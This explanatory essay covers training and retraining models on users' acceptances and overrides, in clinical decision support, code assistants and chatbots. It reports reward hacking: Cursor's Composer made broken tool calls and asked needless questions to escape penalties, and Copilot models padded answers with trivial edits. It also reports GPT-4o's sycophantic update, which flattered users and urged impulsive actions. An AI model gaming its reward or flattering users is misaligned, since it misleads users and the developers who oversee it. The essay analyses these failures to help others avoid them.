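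Whether this is enough for the model to recommend the heart drug depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. The 15 acceptances outweigh the 35 overrides only if each acceptance counts more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each override. Singh and colleagues suggest a capability of about 0.2 for inexperienced doctors. If the other doctors have a capability of 0.9, β₁ must be more than three times β₀. With a smaller ratio, the model still suppresses good advice, though with less confidence.

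The other difficulty is measuring capability. The method alternates between estimating each clinician's capability from how well the current model predicts her choices and re-estimating the value of the actions using the new weights. Agreement with the model therefore counts as competence. A clinician who accepts every recommendation is easy to predict, so she may receive a high weight, while an expert who repeatedly spots the model's mistakes may receive a low one. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, rejecting it if the actions it rates highest are associated with worse results. The difficult-cases example shows why that check needs careful causal analysis.

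They also warn that experienced clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify. And once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the records won't show that dropping it was a mistake. They suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model now rates poorly.

This framework grew out of one live deployment, and Singh and colleagues write that they are still validating its predictions. The five types are already useful as a checklist for reading overrides, but there is no evidence yet that the weighting produces better recommendations.

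### Why an acceptance may mean little

One of the imaginary clinicians in the same paper accepts 95% of all recommendations. If she receives 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them sound, she accepts 950, including at least 50 of the 100 unsound ones. At best, she rejects only the other 50 unsound ones, and 94.7% of the recommendations she accepts (900 of 950) are sound, compared with 90% of those she received. If she accepts at random, the figure stays at 90%, and her acceptances give no information about which recommendations are sound.

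Her 50 overrides might be much more informative. If she is discriminating, all of them identify unsound advice, but if she overrides at random, only about 5 do. Her acceptance rate alone doesn't show which is true. Nor does it prove that she is careless, because a careful person should accept about 95% of the advice from a system that is right 95% of the time. An organisation has to find out how she responds to advice it knows is wrong.

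Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians, all medical graduates or students in at least their third year. The participants marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In one part of the experiment, most participants received notes in which software had already marked and labelled some terms, and they could accept, change or delete each suggestion.

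Participants accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. When the software marked the right words but attached the wrong label, the median participant accepted 17% of the suggestions. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software proposed the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Flagging low-confidence labels made no noticeable difference.

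Individuals accepted between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels, and these rates didn't track skill. The person with the highest rate had scored above average in an earlier part of the study, and the person with the lowest had scored below average. This is a problem for any scheme that weights acceptances by credentials or general competence, since a capable person may still accept suggestions without checking them carefully.

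Participants who saw suggestions also marked fewer of the terms that the software had missed (a median of 58%, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions), although they said in exit surveys that the suggestions had made these terms easier to find. A log of responses to suggestions would not record these omissions, because there was no suggestion to accept or override. A model trained on the finished notes would learn that the omitted terms were not medical terms, a feedback loop that Levy and colleagues warn about. The groups were small, with only three people working without suggestions, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, the result is a good reason to keep records of cases in which the system recommended nothing, and to check some of them.

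Response times can reveal people who accept almost every suggestion. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to classify tweets about pandemic restrictions. One student accepted almost every suggested label and averaged less than a second per tweet, while the others all averaged at least seven seconds. The researchers discarded that student's work. Students agreed with one another more within each of the two groups that received suggestions than in the group without them. The groups with suggestions also matched the experts' labels more often (91% and 83%, against 71%). However, at least 94% of the suggestions were correct on the tweets used for the comparison with experts, and with a worse model the students might have agreed on its mistakes.

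Doctors in ordinary practice also let poor advice stand. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 drug alerts and considered only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the alerts and not the other 182. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among those 182, a developer who treated each alert that wasn't overridden as endorsed would have been wrong in at least 154 cases, or about 85% of them. The proportion may well be lower for other drugs, because the sample covered 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

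### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

People sometimes catch a system's errors. A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool provides unusual evidence of this because it gave screeners wrong scores, which nobody could ethically do on purpose. The screeners decide whether the county should investigate a report. For each child, the tool estimates the risk of removal from home and the risk of another report, and it displays the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

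De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports and compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were evidently using information that the faulty score lacked. The investigations supported their decisions, as social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

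The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, so they were only somewhat more sceptical of the false flags.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied the question again in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a larger data set and a regression analysis. They note that the fault did not affect reports at random, so reports with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. They again found that screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Only 41 reports had a false flag. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither result was significant at the researchers' 1% threshold, but together they are weak evidence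 that the flag led to some unnecessary investigations.

It makes sense that the flag would influence screeners more than the score, since rejecting it meant asking a supervisor. When overriding takes more effort than accepting, an acceptance is weaker evidence of agreement, so the record should note any such requirement. These findings may not hold in other workplaces, because the screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct family history, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

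*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners in the county sent more reports for investigation than junior and temporary staff, given the same scores and kinds of report. This doesn't show who was right. But if the county's mix of staff changed between two versions of the model, a developer without the "person" field could easily mistake the resulting change in decisions for a change in families.

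### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will soon require companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union to keep some of these records. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring and hiring, and some medical devices.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

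Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the supplier's monitoring of the system after sale, and allow the organisation using it to monitor its operation. There is no explicit duty to log whether a person followed each recommendation, or why. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the 2024 text sets out a minimum that includes the identity of the people who verified a match. European standards may eventually provide more detail for other systems, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

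Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. This clearly applies to a system that updates itself on users' responses, but less clearly to a supplier that trains version 2 separately on records from version 1. The 2024 text of Article 10 is broader because it requires suppliers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs affect later inputs. Anyone relying on these provisions should check them against the 2026 changes, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks in the full text.

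The 2024 text also requires suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many outcomes take much longer than that to become known. If a lender deletes its logs after six months and learns two years later whether a borrower repaid, it will no longer know what the model recommended.

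## Training coding assistants and chatbots on users' acceptances

The maker of a coding assistant learns within seconds whether a programmer used a suggestion, while a lender may wait two years to learn whether a loan was a good decision. Some companies now train models directly on such responses from users. In the hospital examples, the records listed the doctor's response and the patient's outcome separately. Here the user's response is often treated as the outcome, so training aims to produce recommendations that people follow, even though being followed is the weakest of the four success labels.

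The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to a numerical reward. To train on live use, the company shows people the model's output, turns what they do with it into a reward, updates the model and deploys the new version. The next round of data comes from that version.

### The reward for Cursor's Tab model

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. If the editor displays the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

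Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of the company's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

With a threshold of 25%, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with rewards of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Choosing *t* means judging how many rejections one acceptance should make up for. At 25%, it makes up for three. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

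Tab does not need a separate estimate of *p*. Its outputs are partly random, and a procedure called policy gradient makes them more likely if they earned a positive reward and less likely if they earned a negative one. An alternative is to put a filter in front of the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

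Policy gradient needs fresh data because its calculation assumes that the model being updated produced the outputs. After one update, the existing data comes from the previous version. Cursor therefore deploys new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data for the next update. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, provides some evidence that freshness matters. In a live test, training a model on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more "engagement depth" than training the same model on prompts from earlier versions' conversations.

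Even with fresh data, we can't tell whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that the model withheld. Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability *q*, for an expected reward of *q*(*p* − 0.25). If a single parameter controls *q* through the logistic function, the average update to that parameter is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.25). When *q* is 1%, the update is about 25 times smaller than when *q* is 50%. A model that has nearly stopped making a useful suggestion can therefore recover only slowly, and it can't recover at all if *q* reaches zero.

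### Higher acceptance rates from fewer suggestions

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The main benefit was fewer rejected suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) mentions that programmers at ZoomInfo accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. If the old Tab model had the same rate, programmers would have accepted 33 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 67. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 34 and reject about 45.

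GitHub published similar figures in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025). The last column of the table multiplies the two changes, treating both as relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
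| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release led to many more accepted suggestions. The later ones mostly showed programmers fewer unwanted suggestions. This is useful because interruptions break concentration, but if a company reports only its acceptance rate, the tool seems to be helping more with the code. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a filter that blocked some suggestions before display raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that the tool completed.

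### How Composer gained reward without helping

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, according to its 2026 account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' interactions. Before release, it runs the updated model on benchmarks to check that it hasn't got worse.

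In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two effects are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

They also describe two ways in which Composer gained reward without helping. The agent has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes failed attempts less likely, so broken calls replace them even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative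 examples.

The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some requests are ambiguous and call for a question, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

Both problems resemble the lender's missing data on rejected applicants, but here the model could improve its score by causing its failures to be left out of the data. Organisations that discard incomplete or invalid cases before training should therefore check whether the model's behaviour affects which cases they discard.

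### Copilot's grader

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, uses programmers' responses less directly. GitHub first trained its edit-suggestion model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model often suggested no edits to unfinished code. Pull requests don't record the order of edits or the attempts that programmers abandon, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded staff volunteers' editing sessions, trained on those, and later added reinforcement learning with a large language model as the grader.

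Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the latest version. Fixed rules reject some outputs, such as edits that prevent working code from compiling. A grader scores the remaining edits from 0 to 1. Edits that score at least 0.8 receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Programmers' acceptances and dismissals help calibrate the grader. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent compared the grader's verdicts with these recorded responses and revised the grader's instructions, which reduced false negatives by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1% on the calibration examples.

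This makes it harder for a careless acceptance to affect the model, though a mistake that many programmers make could still influence the grader's instructions. A grader can also create new incentives. Microsoft tried a bonus for responses containing several edits, but dropped it after models padded their answers with pointless edits, such as trivial comments.

### Hearts, thumbs and the GPT-4o update

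Chatbot users seldom give explicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a "Love" (heart) reaction. They trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the heart reward with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart when they end a conversation. The prediction model also penalised some appropriate refusals, since people rarely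 give hearts to refusals.

The best-known failure involving such feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so this case can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

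OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

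OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if these problems are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

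OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings. It thinks they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

Nie and colleagues at Meta were more cautious in 2026, finding that models trained to predict thumbs-ups or continued conversation were unsuitable as direct rewards. People often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the prediction model scored long answers above questions. This is the opposite of Composer's bias, which suggests that the direction of the error depends heavily on the details of the reward. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and goodbyes are common. Meta now uses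 these predictions only to help choose training examples from several candidate responses.

Changing the reward doesn't remove all of earlier models' influence. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number in the chatbot's responses rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attributed the increase to the conversation histories in the training prompts, since chatbots tend to copy the style of earlier messages.

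### What an acceptance measures

An accepted suggestion may be correct, or it may be a convenient starting point that the programmer intends to rewrite. The programmer may also have pressed Tab without reading it carefully, much as the clinicians described earlier accepted wrong labels for medical terms. The simplified Cursor reward is 0.75 in all three cases, and also when the suggestion has a bug that nobody notices until later.

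Acceptance also depends on who receives the suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Developers accepted suggestions more often if they, or the project they were working on, had a history of acceptances. A small neural network that used these histories and the circumstances of each suggestion predicted responses with 92.2% accuracy on a data set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Its two most important inputs were the version of the editing software and the developer's past acceptance rate. A large language model asked for predictions was only about 49% accurate, no better than guessing. A model trained on pooled acceptances could easily learn the preferences of people who accept many suggestions, though code quality may also affect what they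 accept.

The way the editor displays suggestions can matter as much to users' responses as the model does. In one of Microsoft's experiments, the editor stopped repeating ignored suggestions in a different form, while the model stayed the same. Dismissals fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances. In another, Microsoft turned off a feature that displays a suggestion gradually as it arrives, and acceptances fell by 10.2%. Anyone who pools responses from before and after such a change may mistake an improvement in the editor for an improvement in the suggestions.

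The definition of a rejection can be arbitrary. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of Cursor's training loop. The software records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading the suggestion. RLinf had too few real users to test the system, so it trained a small model on scores from a language model instead. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this is weak evidence of how programmers would respond.

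Checking whether people keep the text they accept can reveal problems that acceptance counts miss. Microsoft counts the characters that a person accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. When it tested its new Copilot model without changing the editor, the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but retained characters fell by 13.3% at 30 seconds and 11.6% at five minutes. Dismissals rose by 12.2%. When Microsoft combined the model with several changes to the editor, retained characters were no longer lower by a statistically significant amount, and it released the model. Retained characters are also an imperfect measure, since a model can increase the count by writing longer suggestions.

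The choice of signal can change which suggestions a model learns to show. Suppose programmers accept 40% of one kind of suggestion but soon delete half of what they accept, while they accept only 30% of another kind but keep 90% of it. With the Tab reward, the first kind earns 0.15 on average and the second earns 0.05, so the model should show both and will favour the first where it must choose. If the code must instead survive to earn the 0.75 reward, and every other displayed suggestion earns −0.25, the first kind earns −0.05 on average and the second earns 0.02, so the model should show only the second.

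Waiting longer doesn't necessarily make survival a better label. Code may survive because it works or because nobody has looked at it, and programmers may delete good code when a product's requirements change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 analyses that measured survival in different ways. For agents that worked under human supervision, mostly Copilot, the method affected the size of the difference between agent and human code but not its direction. For Devin, an autonomous agent, the method determined whether its code appeared to last longer than human code. A company that rewards survival therefore needs to choose its measure in advance and check whether other reasonable measures would lead to a different model.

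Survival data are also selective labels, since they exist only for code that somebody accepted.

### Failures that live users catch

In reply to these concerns, Cursor's developers reasonably argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment simply gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and will react badly if it doesn't help them. Each attempt to exploit the reward then becomes a kind of bug report. Training on live use also avoids having to simulate the user, which is harder than simulating a computer.

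A reward model rated the 12th version of Meta's character chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, an unusually high rate. In the live test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth barely changed. The reward model had learned patterns that did not hold more widely, and the drop in engagement showed up only when people used the chatbot. Meta now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

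Meta's live test worked because it measured something other than the reward model's score. OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to GPT-4o's reward, so a favourable result was weak evidence that the model had improved. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken tool calls, which would have counted against Composer. Users can't correct a reward if the company ignores their complaints or measures success only by the user response it trained the model to produce.

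Even a broad set of live measurements can miss some faults. During the development of Copilot's new model, two candidates met all of Microsoft's quantitative criteria, including those from A/B tests. Staff then tested them further and found that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. In response, Microsoft added a small set of test cases for known faults, which it must run on each new candidate before releasing it to users.

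As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects people to respond less often but to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This may make live feedback clearer. But people will also have more code to check at once, so their acceptance of the whole result may be weaker evidence that any particular part is correct.

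## Estimating the effect of retraining when outcomes confirm the advice

A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion may discover the bug the next day, but in other settings, following bad advice destroys the evidence that it was bad. The usual example is a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a man with a treatable illness will die, and his doctors believe it. They stop trying to cure him and give him palliative care, which relieves symptoms, and he dies. The hospital then records the prediction as correct, and a new model trained on that record learns that patients like him die.

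*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates repeated retraining on such records. In its example, only false positives can spread. A false positive here is a prediction of death for a patient who would have survived with treatment. The opposite mistake doesn't spread because a patient wrongly predicted to live receives treatment and dies anyway, so the record correctly shows a death.

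### How the simulation works

A hospital can't observe who would have survived, so the researchers started with records of known outcomes and changed some of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on records that no model has influenced, and choose a threshold that gives the desired false positive rate, for example 20%. Patients who score above the threshold are "predicted to die".
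2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients whose true outcomes are known.
3. For each survivor whom the model predicted to die, decide at random whether the clinician acts on the prediction. With a probability equal to the clinician's trust, γ, the label changes from "survived" to "died". All other labels stay the same.
4. Update the model using the new batch, including the changed labels.
5. Choose the threshold again so that the false positive rate is 20% according to the labels now on file, then return to step 2 with the next batch.

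Suppose a batch has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die whatever anyone does. The model flags 20% of the other 900, or 180 people. With full trust, all 180 die, and the new data contain 280 deaths, so 28% of the labels are positive instead of 10%. With half trust, 90 of them die and 19% of the labels are positive. In general, if π is the true share of positives and *F* is the false positive rate, then

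share of labels that are positive = π + (1 − π) × *F* × γ.

With full trust, 180 of the 280 recorded deaths, or 64%, are the model's own mistakes. With half trust, the figure is 47%.

Anyone about to retrain a model can use this formula to estimate how contaminated a batch is. The value of *F* should come from data that predate the model's use, because some of its false positives appear as true positives in later data. The formula also assumes that acting on a wrong prediction always causes the outcome. If only half of the wrongly flagged patients would die under palliative care, the last term must also be multiplied by one half. At a trust level of one half, 14.5% of the labels would then be positive.

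### Why the error grows while the AUC stays the same

The false positive rate rises in later rounds partly because of step 5. To see why, suppose retraining never changes how the model ranks patients, and the developer chooses the threshold using only the latest batch.

After the first round with full trust, the batch contains 720 people labelled as survivors. The old model flagged none of them, because everyone it flagged has died. To restore a false positive rate of 20%, the developer lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. But the model would still flag patients like the original 180, so it now flags 324 of every 900 true survivors, or 36%, while the developer measures 20%.

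If *r* is the target rate, each round changes the true false positive rate from *F* to *r* + γ(1 − *r*)*F*. This formula gives the first two rows of the table. In the other two, the developer keeps all the data, starting with an uncontaminated set the same size as each later batch.

| Data used to choose the threshold | Trust | Start | After 1 update | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
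| Latest batch only | Full | 20% | 36% | 59% | 91% |
| Latest batch only | Half | 20% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| All data so far | Full | 20% | 28% | 36% | 47% |
| All data so far | Half | 20% | 24% | 27% | 30% |

With full trust, the rate eventually approaches 100% even if the developer keeps all the data, though much more slowly. The rate never exceeds one third with half trust. A few clinicians who act independently of the model can therefore be enough to stop the error from growing, as long as they disagree with the model in all kinds of cases.

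The AUC is the same in every row because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. But the threshold determines which patients receive treatment and which receive palliative care.

### The intensive-care experiment

Adam and colleagues ran their simulation on MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used the records of 31,269 patients who had stayed at least 48 hours, with 47 features for each patient, such as heart rate and blood test results. About 10% of the patients died. The records run from 1996 to 2019, though the database obscures the exact years to protect privacy.

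To test the AUC, they shuffled the records and trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on 10% of them. They used another 70% for successive updates and the remaining 20%, with the true labels, for testing. The false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC remained stable. The model's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, got worse.

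The AUC is not always so steady. In another experiment they kept the records in order and updated a random forest, which combines many decision trees, every year. Without feedback, the updated model had a much higher AUC than one trained only on the first two years, but with feedback it did worse. A flexible model can learn which individual survivors have the wrong label, and this changes its ranking as well as its threshold. A hospital may not see the AUC fall, because its own records contain the wrong labels.

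The researchers also compared several ways of updating a logistic regression. They either made one small adjustment to the model's weights or refit it fully, using either recent data or everything collected so far. A single adjustment based on the latest batch produced the largest increase in false positives. The two methods that used all the data, including the original training set, produced the smallest increases.

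Refitting on only the past year's data was one of the worst methods. It is normally good practice, and Nestor and colleagues had earlier found it the best choice at the same hospital, because a model trained only on recent records adapted fastest when the hospital changed its electronic record system in 2008. But a feedback loop contaminates the recent records. The oldest records include patients who looked likely to die, received treatment and survived. Without these cases to correct its mistakes, the model has hardly any evidence that such patients can live.

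A hospital therefore has to choose between old records, which may no longer describe its patients, and new ones, which the model has influenced. Training on both is a reasonable compromise if there are many old records, but it only slows the growth of the error.

In one set of simulations, the false positive rate also rose more slowly when clinicians relied on the model less. The clinicians used the model's prediction a fixed share of the time, between 50% and 100%, and otherwise used their own judgement. Their own false positive rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, made little difference.

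In another set, the researchers calculated clinicians' trust from the model's false positive rate on the original training data, so a rate of 30% led to 70% trust in the next round. Adjusting trust this way helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose over time, which lowered its false positive rate on the original data and so raised trust, even as the model made more mistakes on new patients.

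Real clinicians would have less information than the simulated ones, who knew the model's error rate on uncontaminated data. Doctors would see patients die after the model had predicted it, and might well trust the model more.

### Models that predict their own outputs

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues asked which design choices make the problem worse. They describe its end point as a model that predicts its own outputs instead of the outcome its developers care about. In the simplified example with full trust, the model eventually flags every patient, every patient dies, and the records show no errors.

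This study also used two public data sets, on income and credit risk, and neural networks of different sizes. Except where noted, every false positive became a wrong label, as if the model made the decisions alone. The study counted only errors that create false labels. It left out correct predictions that prevent the predicted outcome, which need different remedies.

The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. Developers often choose the one with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues suggest setting a lowest acceptable F1 score and choosing the threshold with the fewest false positives among those that reach it, which gave a rate of 9%. The model with the lower rate had a better average AUC after 2002.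 In the largest network, it also started with a worse F1 score but ended with a better one. With enough data, developers can instead simulate several rounds of retraining for each threshold and choose the one that does best over the whole period.

No false positive rate is safe for every task, because the number of wrong labels also depends on how many negative cases there are. A rate of 1% makes 0.99% of the labels wrong if 99% of cases are negative, but only 0.01% if 1% are.

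When the initial false positive rate was 10%, network size had no clear effect on deterioration, but at 20%, the deeper networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression. Without feedback, the largest network performed better than logistic regression once enough data had accumulated, so a developer who tests models on data unaffected by feedback may choose the one that will deteriorate fastest. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of preventing a network from memorising its training data, substantially reduced the deterioration.

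Updating more often did little harm if the developer kept all the data. When the developer trained on only the latest 5,000 cases, updating after every 500 new cases was worse than updating after every 2,500.

The researchers compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where a random half of the errors became labels, with a model with a 10% rate, where all the errors did. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. This is probably because random corrections leave some correct labels among the highest-scoring survivors, while a stricter threshold leaves none. If staff override only borderline predictions, the records will lack the cases that would do most to correct the model.

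These are worst-case simulations, and Adam and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for every model and data set. They cite one analysis of a system in use, Malik (2020), which found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit for a related problem, in which a model's outputs directly become labels. In their example, a model suggests tags for photographs. Some people write their own tags and others accept the model's, and the developer later collects both for retraining. Google has had this problem with translations, and its researchers began to watermark their translation system's output to avoid training on it.

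Suppose each round adds *m* cases labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. Let δ be the largest amount by which a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data. If 70% of the cooks in the training photos are women and the model labels 72% of them as women, its δ is at least two percentage points. Then, however many rounds there are,

increase in the model's bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

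Let *h* be the share of new labels that come from people, and *B* the extra bias in the training data once it has stopped changing. People's labels have no extra bias and the model's have *B* + δ, so the average for new data is (1 − *h*)(*B* + δ). This must equal *B*, because the bias has stopped changing. Solving for the model's total extra bias, *B* + δ, gives δ/*h*, which is the limit above.

If δ is one percentage point and the model supplies half of the new labels, the bias can grow by at most two points. The limit rises to five points if the model supplies 80% of the labels, and to 100 points, which gives no protection, if it supplies 99%.

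The loop is therefore stable if people supply a reasonable share of the labels and each new model closely reproduces the bias of its training data without adding to it. Whether a model does so depends partly on how it chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, although two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses, while one that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities will call two thirds of them nurses and leave the bias unchanged. A hospital model that flags everyone above a threshold is more like the model that always picks the likelier label.

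In the first of three tasks used to test the limit, a model sorted small images into ten classes, and half of the images were dogs. The data grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. The share of images the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved by 1.6% in the first case and 2.4% in the second because the models had more data. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the bias has stayed the same.

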